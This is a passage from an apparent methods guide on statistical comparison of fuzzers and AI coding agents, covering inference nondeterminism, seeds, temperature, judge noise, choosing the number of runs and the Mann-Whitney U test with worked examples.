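These differences begin with rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that summarizes a paper of the same name, gives an example. A computer that calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰).

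Parallel hardware alone does not explain the variation. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token, and graphics chips do this in parallel. A common explanation for the variation was that the parts of a calculation finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test of this idea in which a graphics chip multiplied the same two large grids of numbers 1,000 times and got exactly the same answer each time.

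The main cause is instead that the server processes requests in batches of varying size. LMSYS explains that the software splits a long sum into blocks whose size depends on the batch, so changing the batch size changes the order of addition and slightly alters the rounding. Willison quotes Thinking Machines' observation that this also happens on other kinds of processor.

Bjarnason and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) showing that rounding errors, hardware configuration and batch size all affect whether results at temperature 0 are reproducible. Running half of a comparison on a different type of chip may therefore introduce a difference unrelated to the systems themselves.

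Thinking Machines solved this by rewriting the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to the forum post, 1,000 repetitions of a request at temperature 0 had produced 80 different texts, but produced only one with the new routines. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload. In September 2025, LMSYS described work to bring this approach to SGLang.

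Gond, Kamath and colleagues write in *LLM-42* that the available methods for getting repeatable answers have drawbacks. Turning off batching makes a server much slower. The rewritten routines allow batching, but developers have to write them, and they slow down all requests, including those that don't need repeatable answers.

Deterministic inference, in which the same request always gets the same answer, is practical for evaluators who run a model on their own machines and can accept lower speed. Evaluators who use a hosted model depend on what the provider offers. An agent's runs can also differ for reasons outside the model, such as a web search that returns new results or a command that sometimes exceeds its time limit.

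### A repeatable run is still one draw

If an evaluator makes everything deterministic, ten runs with seed 0 give ten identical scores. Their standard deviation is zero, but it doesn't measure how much scores vary between seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the score for seed 0 could easily be 1.5 points above or below the system's average.

The risk of a wrong ranking is the same as with a single run of each system. If the ranking is wrong, the evaluator will get the same wrong ranking on every repetition.

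A deterministic run at temperature 0 has the same weakness, even though it uses no seed. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as spacing, punctuation or capitalization, shifted models' scores substantially. A repeatable score at temperature 0 is therefore one of many that the system could have received under equally reasonable conditions. An evaluator can estimate how much those scores vary by repeating the benchmark with several trivial variations of the prompt.

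The best way to use seeds is to choose a list in advance, such as 0 to 9, and give each run a different seed, so that the runs are separate draws. Choosing the list beforehand stops the evaluator from reporting only the seeds that gave the best results, and publishing it lets other people repeat any run, as far as the software allows. Reusing a single seed helps with debugging, when a developer wants to see the same failure again.

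Evaluators sometimes give both systems the same seeds, hoping that good and bad luck will affect both equally. If each system's score has a standard deviation of σ and the scores from runs with the same seed have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between the two systems is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

If two systems' scores on runs that share seeds have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between them is half what it would be with unrelated runs, so the evaluator needs half as many runs for the same precision. Sharing seeds doesn't help if the correlation is zero.

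When two systems share a random seed, the correlation between their results is probably close to zero in most comparisons. Two language models assign different probabilities to each token, so the same random numbers soon produce different texts. Zhang and colleagues found that runs of a single fuzzer diverged even with a fixed seed, so the results of two different fuzzers are unlikely to be strongly correlated. Sharing seeds does no harm, but it doesn't justify analysing the runs as matched pairs.

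Using the same seeds for both systems is worthwhile when the seed determines the test itself. For instance, if a benchmark randomly generates game levels or simulated customers, both systems should face the same ones.

### Temperature can reverse a ranking

Temperature also affects performance, much more for some models than for others. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 did about equally well at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and at 0. DeepSWE-preview's solve rate was lower at 0 than at its recommended temperature of 1.0, by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 points on R2E-Gym. The researchers conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems.

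On R2E-Gym, setting the temperature to 0 reversed a ranking. DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 34.4% to 23.9% at the recommended temperatures but lost by 19.2% to 22.3% at temperature 0. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, since the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points here. On nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview stayed ahead at temperature 0, but its lead shrank from 15 points to 4.

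DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra training. An evaluator who compared the two models on R2E-Gym only at temperature 0 would conclude that this training had made the model worse, and more runs at that temperature would only strengthen the conclusion.

The right temperature depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to use should normally test each one with its recommended settings, because that is how people will run it. The test then compares each model together with its settings, which often include more than temperature. For Qwen3-32B, Bjarnason and colleagues also used top-k, which limited the choice to the 20 most likely tokens, and top-p, which kept only the most likely tokens that together reached a probability of 95%.

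Comparing two models at the same temperature may not isolate the effect of training, because any temperature, including 0, can suit one model better than the other. It is safer to test several temperatures and report all the results. If researchers instead pick the best temperature for each model, they should give both the same amount of tuning, on tasks that don't count towards the final score.

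### Seed files, prompts and other starting points

A fuzzer's seed files can change a comparison just as much. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on four targets, starting from either an empty file or a small valid one. For nm and objdump, which inspect compiled programs, the valid file was a compiled program that prints "hello world". For cxxfilt, which decodes names in compiled C++ code, it was a string of 16 random characters, and for the video tool FFmpeg it was a generated video. The table shows the median number of crashing inputs after 24 hours.

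| Target | AFL, empty file | AFLFast, empty file | AFL, valid file | AFLFast, valid file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 448 | 1,239 | 23 | 24 |
| objdump | 6.5 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| cxxfilt | 540.5 | 1,400 | 572.5 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 | 369.5 | 102 | 129 |

On nm, AFLFast found almost three times as many crashing inputs as AFL when both started from an empty file, but the two were about equal when they started from a valid file (p = 0.83). On cxxfilt, AFLFast had a large lead with either starting file. On FFmpeg, it found significantly more crashing inputs only with the valid file.

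Klees and colleagues also tested AFL with its coverage tracking turned off, which makes it a much simpler fuzzer. On FFmpeg, this version found no crashing inputs starting from the empty file, but about 5,000 starting from the generated video, far more than AFL or AFLFast.

Repeated runs measure the variation within one set-up, so an evaluator has to change the set-up to learn whether the result holds elsewhere. More runs of the nm experiment with the same empty file would never have revealed how much AFLFast's lead depended on that file. Klees and colleagues also want researchers to explain where their seed files came from and, ideally, to publish them. They favour including an empty file because it can serve as input to any program that reads files. Both fuzzers must also start from the same files, but in some published comparisons they don't.

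For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a seed file is whatever the evaluator supplies at the start, including the prompt, any few-shot examples (solved examples in the prompt) and the initial state of the files and tools an agent can use. The scaffold affects results in a similar way. Devstral-2 had a large lead over DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold but almost none with R2E-Gym.

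A prompt without examples is a useful baseline, much like an empty seed file, but it still needs instructions, and no wording is neutral. An evaluator who wants to make a general claim should therefore run both systems on several reasonable prompts and report the results for each prompt separately. The claim is much stronger if one system wins with every prompt. If the winner depends on the prompt, users need to know that, and an average over the prompts would hide it.

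Few-shot examples can also give away answers. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing rare diseases that shows a language model two solved cases similar to the current patient's. The cases came from a bank of 200 patients who were also in the benchmark. Chen excluded each patient's own case and any case with an identical diagnosis code, but 51 of the 1,122 patients still got an example whose diagnosis the benchmark would accept as correct for them. The leak doesn't seem to have inflated the results. The system ranked the correct disease first for 15.7% of these patients and 36.2% of the others, and excluding the 51 barely changed its improvement over the baseline.

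### Noise from the grader

When another language model judges the answers, its decisions vary too. The company MiroMind tested this in *MiroEval* (2026) for a benchmark of systems that search the web and write research reports. A GPT model graded each report three times, covering four systems and 30 tasks. The systems' overall scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and their ranking stayed the same.

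The ranking was fairly safe, because neighbouring systems were more than 2 points apart on average. The judge was less consistent on factual accuracy, which it checked by searching the web. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports scored 73.7, 70.0 and 72.7. The experiment reused the same reports, so it didn't measure how much the systems would vary if they wrote new ones.

Changing the judge had a much larger effect. When MiroMind replaced the GPT judge with Gemini models on 70 tasks, the overall scores of six systems rose by 13 to 17 points. Comparing one system's score from the GPT judge with another's from the Gemini judge would therefore be meaningless. The six systems kept the same order, but OpenAI's lead over MiroThinker-1.7 shrank from 1.2 points to 0.1. Rewording the GPT judge's instructions, a smaller change, lowered the scores of four systems by 0.5 to 1.6 points and left their order unchanged.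 MiroMind has an interest in these results because its own MiroThinker-H1 ranks first on the benchmark.

An evaluator should use the same judge, with the same version and instructions, for both systems. Suppose that the system's own variation has variance σ_s² and the judge's has σ_j². If the evaluator makes n runs and has the judge grade each one g times, the variance of the average score is

(σ_s² + σ_j²/g)/n.

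Grading the same answers again reduces only the random variation from the judge, while new runs also reduce the variation in the system's answers. Repeated grading is therefore worthwhile mainly when it is much cheaper than another run. Neither method corrects for a judge that consistently favours one system's style, so evaluators also need to compare the judge's decisions with those of people.

### Measuring the noise before a comparison

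An evaluator can measure these sources of variation together by comparing a system with itself. Chen did this by accident with *CausalOdyssey*, which uses four agents in sequence. Only the first agent ranks the possible diseases. The other three check the result, suggest a further test and write a summary. Chen removed each of these three in turn and reran the system on 624 patients, using two lengths for the list of possible diseases.

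None of these changes could affect the ranking, but the percentage of patients whose correct disease was ranked first still changed by between −1.8 and +2.4 points, because the first agent sampled new answers at temperature 0.3. The largest change, +2.4 points, came from removing the agent that writes the summary. That gain could be mistaken for evidence that writing a summary afterwards makes the diagnosis worse.

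Chen recommends reporting how much an unchanged system varies alongside any test of its parts. Like Zhang and colleagues' empty program, this shows how large a difference can appear when nothing relevant has changed. It also helps find mistakes in the test environment. If two identical copies of a system get clearly different scores over many runs, something other than chance is affecting one of them, such as a slower machine or files left over from an earlier run.

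### Settings to record

For each run, an evaluator should save the score on every target or task, along with these settings:

| Setting | For a fuzzer | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version, options and any changes to the code | Model version, numerical precision and scaffold version |
| Test | Version of each target and how the evaluator compiled it | Benchmark version and any tasks left out |
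| Starting point | The seed files, or a note that the file was empty | Full prompt, few-shot examples, tools and initial files |
| Randomness | Random seed for each run | Temperature, top-p, top-k and sampling seed for each run |
| Limits | Length of the run, processor cores and memory | Maximum context length, output length, tool calls and time |
| Machine | Processor, operating system and number of runs at once | Chips, serving software and batch settings, or the provider and dates |
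| Scoring | Coverage tool or method of counting bugs | Test scripts, or the judge's version, instructions and temperature |
| Failures | Runs that stopped early and how the evaluator treated them | Time-outs, server errors and retries, and how they affected the score |

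## Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much scores vary from run to run. If a coding agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs of each system give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, but a 1-point difference requires 36 runs of each for the same chance. Fuzzing researchers usually make 10, 20 or 30 runs by convention. Twenty or thirty runs are usually enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation, while ten are usually enough only for a difference of about one and a half standard deviations.

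### The procedure

An evaluator can choose the number in five steps:

1. Run a small pilot with the same systems, tasks and settings as the planned comparison.
2. Use the pilot to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation, σ.
3. Name the smallest difference that would change a decision.
4. Calculate how many runs would detect that difference, given a significance level and a statistical power.
5. Compare the cost with the budget. If the runs cost too much, calculate what difference an affordable number could detect, and decide whether the comparison is still worth making.

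For the third step, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends choosing the smallest improvement that would justify adopting the new system and writing it down before any results arrive. Suppose a team would switch to a more expensive model only if it solved at least 3 more tasks in every hundred. With σ at 1.5 points, the team needs four runs of each model. Looking for a 1-point difference would take nine times as many runs and couldn't affect the decision.

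### What a pilot can measure

A standard deviation from a few runs is a rough estimate. If ten pilot runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, assuming normally distributed scores. The number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference is then between 5 and 30. With 20 pilot runs, the range narrows to 6 to 19. Jarmak cites advice from the reinforcement learning researchers Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer to make at least 20 pilot runs, and suggests adding a margin to the calculated number of runs.

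A pilot of that size would cost more than many of the comparisons it is meant to plan. For benchmarks on which each task is simply solved or failed, there is a cheaper way. Two runs of the same system disagree on task i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is twice that task's contribution to the sum in the variance formula for a benchmark score. If D is the share of the N tasks on which two runs disagree, then

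σ ≈ √(D / 2N).

For example, if two runs of an agent disagree on 110 of 500 tasks, D is 0.22 and σ is about 1.5 points. This estimate is steadier than the standard deviation of ten scores because it uses the results of all 500 tasks. But it assumes tasks succeed or fail independently within a run. A server fault that disrupts dozens of tasks at once breaks that assumption, so the evaluator should compare the estimate with the actual spread of scores as more runs finish.

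A fuzzer run gives only one number per target, so this shortcut isn't available. A fuzzing pilot also has to include every target, because the spread on one target can't be used to estimate the spread on another.

### Runs needed on an AI benchmark

If an evaluator runs each system n times and subtracts one average from the other, the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The standard error is how much the difference would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in either direction, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap, Δ, must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

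n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)².

The number of runs grows with the square of σ/Δ, so halving the gap quadruples the runs. Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate the runs needed per agent for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiments:

| True gap (points) | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
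| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter requirements call for more runs. With σ at 1.5, detecting a 2-point gap takes 14 runs at the 1% significance level, or 15 runs at the 5% level if the test is to have 95% power.

The smallest numbers of runs in the table are too low, because the formula treats σ as known. σ can't be estimated from one run of each system. With two runs of each, the estimate is so poor that the gap must exceed 4.3 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to pass a t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages. For a 5-point gap with σ at 1.5, three runs of each agent are a more realistic minimum than two.

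### Noether's formula for a rank test

Fuzzing researchers usually compare ranks instead of averages, so they need a different formula. Zhang and colleagues use one that the statistician Gottfried Noether published in 1987 for the Mann-Whitney U test. The number of runs per fuzzer is

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (6 × (Φ(δ/(√2σ)) − ½)²).

The numerator depends on how demanding the test is, which is set by the significance level α and the probability β of missing a real difference. The power is 1 − β. Each z is the value that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with the probability in the subscript. Zhang and colleagues chose a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new fuzzer is better, with a 5% significance level and 95% power. Both z values are then 1.645, and the numerator is 10.8.

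In the denominator, δ is the true difference between the fuzzers' averages and σ is the baseline's standard deviation. Φ(δ/(√2σ)) is the probability that a run of the better fuzzer beats a run of the other, or one minus the chance of a reversal. Subtracting ½ gives how far this probability is from an even chance. The 6 comes from the test's variability, because the share of run pairs that one fuzzer wins has a standard error of about 1/√(6n) when the two are equally good.

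For 20 runs, that standard error is 0.091. Multiplying it by 3.29, the sum of the two z values, gives 0.30, so the better fuzzer must win 80% of pairs in the long run. For normally distributed results, this is a difference of 1.19 standard deviations. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and the same power, the smallest detectable difference is 1.34 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues expressed this limit as a percentage improvement in throughput. With 20 runs, they could detect an improvement over AFL++ of 3.47% on openssl, but on lcms the improvement had to exceed 53.3%. Even in their cloud test without any target code, it had to exceed 4.25%.

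The formula doesn't require normally distributed results. An evaluator with skewed crash counts can skip δ and σ and choose the smallest win rate that matters. Detecting a fuzzer that wins 70% of pairs takes 46 runs of each fuzzer with Zhang and colleagues' settings, or 33 with a two-sided 5% level and 80% power.

The formula is unreliable when it gives a very small number of runs, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as valid only for ten or more. With their settings, it gives 7.2 runs even when one fuzzer beats the other in every pair of runs, so it can't be used to show that five runs are enough.

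### Why the two formulas disagree

For a 2-point gap and a σ of 1.5, Noether's formula gives 13 runs per system instead of nine, at the same two-sided 5% level and 80% power. The better system wins 82.7% of run pairs, which is 0.327 above one half, so the formula gives 7.85/(6 × 0.327²) = 12.2, rounded up to 13.

Nine runs is slightly too few, which explains part of the difference. A t-test needs ten runs when the evaluator has to estimate σ from those same runs. A rank test needs about 11 because it uses only the order of the scores.

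The remaining two runs come from an approximation in Noether's formula, which uses the standard error that the win rate would have if the systems were equal. When one system wins most pairs, the win rate varies less, so the formula overestimates the number of runs needed. The error shrinks for smaller gaps. For a 1-point gap, the formula gives 40 runs, fairly close to the 36 that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated. An evaluator who plans to use a rank test can safely use the larger number.

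### Where 10, 20 and 30 come from

The fuzzing conventions are based on less calculation. Klees and colleagues made 30 runs in their own experiments but, as Schloegel and colleagues point out, asked other researchers only for "a sufficient number of trials". Others soon treated 30 as the recommendation. The security company Trail of Bits summarized Klees and colleagues' paper in *How to Spot Good Fuzzing Research* (2018) and told readers to look for at least 30 runs per configuration, saying that anomalies then no longer matter. That is true of an occasional freak run, but 30 runs can still miss a small difference.

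FuzzBench makes 20 runs by default, a number Zhang and colleagues also describe as a convention. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, or a number chosen by a power analysis done in advance. They set this minimum because a rank test has little power with small samples and can't reach significance with three runs of each fuzzer. They add that detecting a slight advantage may take far more than ten runs. They also cite Böhme and colleagues (2022), who recommend at least ten programs, ten runs on each and 12 hours per run, and would prefer to double all three.

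The table shows the smallest difference that each number of runs can detect, in standard deviations, according to Noether's formula.

| Runs of each fuzzer | Who uses or recommends it | 80% power, two-sided 5% level | 95% power, one-sided 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Minimum for Schloegel and colleagues and for Böhme and colleagues | 1.54 | 2.03 |
| 20 | FuzzBench's default | 0.98 | 1.19 |
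| 30 | Klees and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | Arcuri and Briand | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Many researchers make fewer runs than any of these. In the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, the most common numbers were 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20, and 83 papers used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment.

### What happens to rankings as runs accumulate

Two studies checked whether the usual numbers of runs give stable results. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues built SENF, a framework that ranks fuzzers by how quickly they find known bugs. They tested eight fuzzers and variants of AFL on 42 small programs with one bug each, making 30 runs of up to 24 hours. Their experiments took more than 284,000 hours of processor time in total.

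After the first ten runs, AFL++ was slightly ahead of AFL and FairFuzz, which were both clearly ahead of AFLFast. After all 30, AFL++ had a larger lead and the other three were about equal. Some change was likely anyway, because SENF ranks fuzzers using significance tests, which can detect smaller differences with more runs. The comparison also follows only one sequence of runs, so it doesn't show how often ten runs would give a misleading ranking.

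In *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran five directed fuzzers 160 times on each of 12 bugs. A directed fuzzer tries to trigger a bug at a given place in a program, and its score is the time it takes. For one bug in cxxfilt, they divided the 160 runs into groups of 10, 20 or 40, as if each group were a separate study, and compared the groups' medians.

The medians of groups of 10 or 20 runs varied considerably, and three of the fuzzers often swapped ranks. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend more than 20 runs. The 14 papers they surveyed averaged 16 runs, and half of them used 10 or fewer.

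The three fuzzers that changed places had similar speeds. Over all 160 runs, the median was 48 seconds for SelectFuzz, 62 for Beacon and 69 for AFLGo. Individual runs of Beacon and AFLGo took from 6 to 242 seconds. The fastest fuzzer, DAFL, had a median of 13 seconds, and the slowest, WindRanger, 154. Twenty runs may be plenty to distinguish DAFL from WindRanger but far too few to distinguish Beacon from AFLGo.

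Zhang and colleagues measured how much the required number of runs varies. They applied Noether's formula to the coverage of 11 fuzzers on 20 targets, which gives 1,100 pairings. Twenty runs would be enough to detect the difference in 54.63% of them. Another 30% needed more than 20 runs but no more than FuzzBench had accumulated over nine experiments, which was usually well over a hundred, and the remaining 15% needed more than that. At least one pair of fuzzers descended from AFL needed more than 20 runs on every target, and at least one pair of less closely related fuzzers did on 17 of the 20.

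Some pairs of fuzzers would need thousands of runs to tell apart. Distinguishing AFLFast from MOpt, another descendant of AFL, on libpng would take 29,378 runs of each. These calculations treat the observed differences as the true ones, so the largest figures are very uncertain. A figure that large means that the two fuzzers perform equally well on that target in practice, and any difference is too small to matter when choosing between them.

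### Fitting the runs into a budget

Zhang and colleagues don't expect anyone to make thousands of runs. Running each of five fuzzers 20 times on each of 23 targets, for 24 hours a run, already takes 55,200 hours of processor time. They suggest using pilot runs to find targets that show clear differences between fuzzers, then using the available processor time on those. This can introduce bias if researchers choose the targets on which their own fuzzer did best in the pilot. Choosing targets by comparing existing fuzzers and discarding the pilot results is safer.

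A fuzzing evaluator can also shorten runs to fit in more of them. With 720 hours of processor time, a fuzzer can make 30 runs of 24 hours or 90 runs of 8 hours. Paaßen and colleagues recommend favouring more runs over longer ones when resources are tight, though they found that runs shorter than 8 hours could give misleading rankings on their programs. Some targets need longer runs. On gif2png, for example, 8-hour runs of AFL would usually have found no crashes.

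Shortening an AI agent's runs usually means giving it fewer steps or less time, which changes the system under test, so full runs are hard to avoid. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 80 benchmark runs they made on their own machines, or roughly 44 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gap between two agents would take about 800 GPU-hours, and detecting a 1-point gap would take about 3,150. Longer tasks would require more GPU time.

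Reusing a baseline's results can reduce the number of new runs needed. If a benchmark's maintainers have already run the baseline 30 times, a developer needs only six runs of a new agent to detect a 2-point gap, instead of nine runs of each. This works only if the test conditions haven't changed since the old runs. The developer could also spend the money on more tasks, but how much that helps depends on whether the claim is about the benchmark's tasks or about others like them.

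If the necessary runs still cost too much, the evaluator can settle for detecting only larger differences. With σ at 1.5, ten runs of each agent will detect a gap of about 1.9 points with 80% power. That is enough for someone who cares only about gains of 3 points or more.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The evaluator should fix the number of runs before seeing which system is ahead. If ten runs of each system give a p-value of 0.08, adding runs until it falls below 0.05 produces far too many false alarms. Each extra test is another opportunity for a significant result to arise by chance, and the evaluator stops as soon as one does, without making the further runs that might have shrunk the difference.

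Suppose two systems are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference after every ten runs of each, up to 50 runs. The chance of finding a significant difference at some point is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. With ten tests, up to 100 runs, it is about 19%. An evaluator who kept adding runs and testing indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference between any two identical systems. Even when a real difference exists, stopping once it is significant tends to exaggerate its size.

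An evaluator who wants to save money by stopping early can plan several tests and use a stricter threshold for each. The simplest method is to divide 0.05 by the number of planned tests. With five tests, the evaluator stops only if a p-value falls below 0.01, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. Designs made for repeated testing allow a looser threshold of about 0.016 for each test. Stopping early is especially useful for expensive agents, because a large difference will usually show up in the first or second test.

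The evaluator can also reasonably increase the number of runs if σ turns out to be larger than the pilot suggested, as long as they look only at the spread within each system and not at the gap between systems. The plan should also be to replace any run that fails, for example because a cloud machine shuts down or an AI provider's servers stop responding, regardless of how well the system was doing.

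### When only three runs are affordable

Even three runs of each system can show that a large lead was a fluke. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. After one run of each, one configuration was ahead by 0.054 on average, mostly because of a 0.3 lead on a single task. When Jarmak ran both configurations three times, the average lead fell to 0.0035. The lead on the single task disappeared because it had come from one unusually low score for the other configuration.

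But three runs are too few to tell which of two closely matched agents is better. Suppose agent A scores 33.0%, 34.5% and 36.0%, and agent B scores 31.0%, 32.5% and 34.0%. A leads by 2 points on average, and each agent's standard deviation is 1.5 points. A t-test gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the results are compatible with A being much better or slightly worse. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4.6 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

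The evaluator should report all six scores, the average gap with its interval, and the smallest gap the experiment could reliably detect. The evaluator should not conclude that the agents are equally good. If earlier experiments with the same agents and tasks provide a better estimate of σ, using it narrows the interval to between −0.4 and 4.4 points and lowers the detectable gap to 3.4 points. The evaluator should say where that estimate came from.

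Calculating power from the observed gap doesn't help. As Jarmak explains, it mostly restates the p-value, because a small observed gap always gives low power and a large one gives high power. The detectable gap is more informative because it depends on the number of runs and the spread, not on which system happened to do well.

A significant result from so few runs also needs caution. If the true gap is 1 point and the evaluator already knows that σ is 1.5, three runs of each agent will give a significant result only about 13% of the time. The observed gap has to be at least 2.4 points to be significant, so every significant result will either more than double the true gap or, occasionally, favour the wrong agent. Publishing the outcome of every task in every run lets others add runs with the same settings and get a better estimate.

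## Applying the rank test and measuring the size of a difference

The Mann-Whitney U test pools the runs of two systems, ranks them by score and checks whether one system's runs rank higher than chance would explain. It suits fuzzers, whose results are often lopsided. For AI benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, Welch's t-test, which compares averages, is slightly more sensitive and gives the difference in points. With three runs of each system, the rank test can't reach significance at the 5% level however far apart the scores are, and the usual alternatives don't solve this.

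### The calculation by hand

Suppose an evaluator runs agents A and B five times each on a benchmark of 500 tasks. These invented scores are the percentages of tasks solved:

- A: 31.0, 32.4, 30.6, 31.8, 33.0
- B: 32.0, 33.4, 32.8, 34.2, 31.4

B averages 32.76% and A 31.76%, a gap of 1 percentage point. To apply the test, the evaluator numbers all ten scores from lowest to highest.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
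|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.6 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.2 |
| Agent | A | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | B |

B's ranks add up to 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 34. The lowest possible total for five runs is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and subtracting it gives U = 19. Comparing each of B's five runs with each of A's five makes 25 pairs, and U is also the number of these pairs that B wins. B's 31.4 beats two of A's scores, its 32.0 beats three, its 32.8 beats four, and its 33.4 and 34.2 beat all five. A wins the other six pairs.

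The p-value comes from counting the possible arrangements of ranks. If the agents didn't differ, B's five runs would be equally likely to occupy any five of the ten ranks, which gives 252 arrangements. B loses 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 pairs in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of them, respectively, so B does at least as well as it did here in 28 arrangements. A does at least that well in another 28, so the two-sided p-value is 56/252, or about 0.22.

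A 1-point lead in these ten runs is therefore weak evidence that B is better. With five runs of each agent, B would have had to win at least 23 of the 25 pairs to reach the 5% level.

Ties are common, because scores on 500 tasks come in steps of 0.2 points and fuzzers often find no crashes. Tied runs each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and a tied pair counts as half a win. When runs tie, the evaluator should use software that calculates the p-value from the observed ranks.

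### Â12 and the chance of a reversal

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the effect size Â12. For B against A, it is 19/25, or 0.76, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

Subtracting Â12 from 1 gives 0.24, which estimates how often comparing one run of each agent would put A first. The reversal formula, applied to the gap and standard deviations of these scores, gives 25%. Unlike the formula, Â12 doesn't require normally distributed scores, so it also works for skewed crash counts. If some pairs are tied, the 0.24 includes half of them.

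An Â12 from five runs of each agent is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.95, so A might rank first in anywhere from 5% to 65% of comparisons of single runs.

Researchers often call an Â12 of 0.56 a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one, following thresholds that Vargha and Delaney suggested. These labels describe the difference relative to the variation between runs, so they can make a trivial difference look important. On jsoncpp, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that LibFuzzer reached about three more regions than AFL on average. Neither fuzzer varied much from run to run, so LibFuzzer's Â12 must be close to 1, although its advantage is only 0.5% of the code reached. Reports should therefore give the difference in ordinary units alongside Â12.

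### What a significant result means

A significant U test is evidence that one system would score higher than the other in more than half of all run pairs. Klees and colleagues describe the test this way, but they also write of showing that one fuzzer's median is greater. Schloegel and colleagues explain that the median reading requires the two sets of results to have the same distribution except for a shift. Plotting each fuzzer's results would then give two curves of the same shape, one further to the right.

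Without that condition, the U test can favour the fuzzer with the lower median. Suppose fuzzer X finds 50 crashes in 60% of its runs and none in the rest, while fuzzer Y finds 40 crashes in 60% of its runs and 60 in the rest. X has the higher median, 50 against 40. But if we compare a random run of each, X finds more crashes only when it finds 50 and Y finds 40, which happens 36% of the time. Y finds more the other 64% of the time, so with enough runs the U test will favour Y.

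This distinction helps explain a result in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), which used simulated data to measure how often several tests give false alarms, meaning significant results when the two distributions have the same centre. When one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, the U test had a very high rate of false alarms, and the rate rose with more data. Two such distributions can have the same centre and still have a win rate other than one half, which a larger sample makes easier to detect. The test was probably detecting this real difference in win rate rather than a difference in medians.

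Unequal spreads can also make the p-value unreliable, because its calculation assumes that, if neither system is better, their results have identical distributions, including the same spread. In the same simulations, the U test gave false alarms more than 10% of the time at every sample size when the distributions had two peaks and different standard deviations. An evaluator who sees very different spreads can use the Brunner-Munzel test, a variant of the rank test that allows for them, but it needs at least about ten runs of each system.

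### gif2png and nm

Klees and colleagues report a case in which a lead of almost a third was not statistically significant. They ran AFLFast and AFL 30 times each on the image converter gif2png. AFLFast found a median of 51 crashing inputs in 24 hours and AFL a median of 39, but the p-value was above 0.05. Matching every AFLFast run with every AFL run gives 900 pairs, and one fuzzer has to find more crashing inputs in about 65% of them for the difference to be significant. AFLFast must have done so in fewer, so in a comparison of single runs it would have failed to find more than AFL at least 35% of the time.

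AFLFast may still have a modest advantage on this target, because with 30 runs the test fails to detect a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not.

On nm, the medians were 1,239 for AFLFast and 448 for AFL, and the p-value was below 10⁻¹³. With 30 runs of each fuzzer, a p-value that small is possible only if AFLFast beat AFL in at least 97% of the pairs of runs. The pair of single runs that put AFL ahead on nm was therefore a rare result, while a similar reversal on gif2png would not be surprising.

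### The floor on p-values from small samples

The U test's minimum p-value depends only on the number of runs. Schloegel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented fuzzers. The first reaches coverage of 1,000, 1,002 and 1,001 in three runs, and the second reaches 1,208, 1,207 and 1,205. The fuzzers are about 200 apart and each varies by only 2 or 3 across its runs, yet the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

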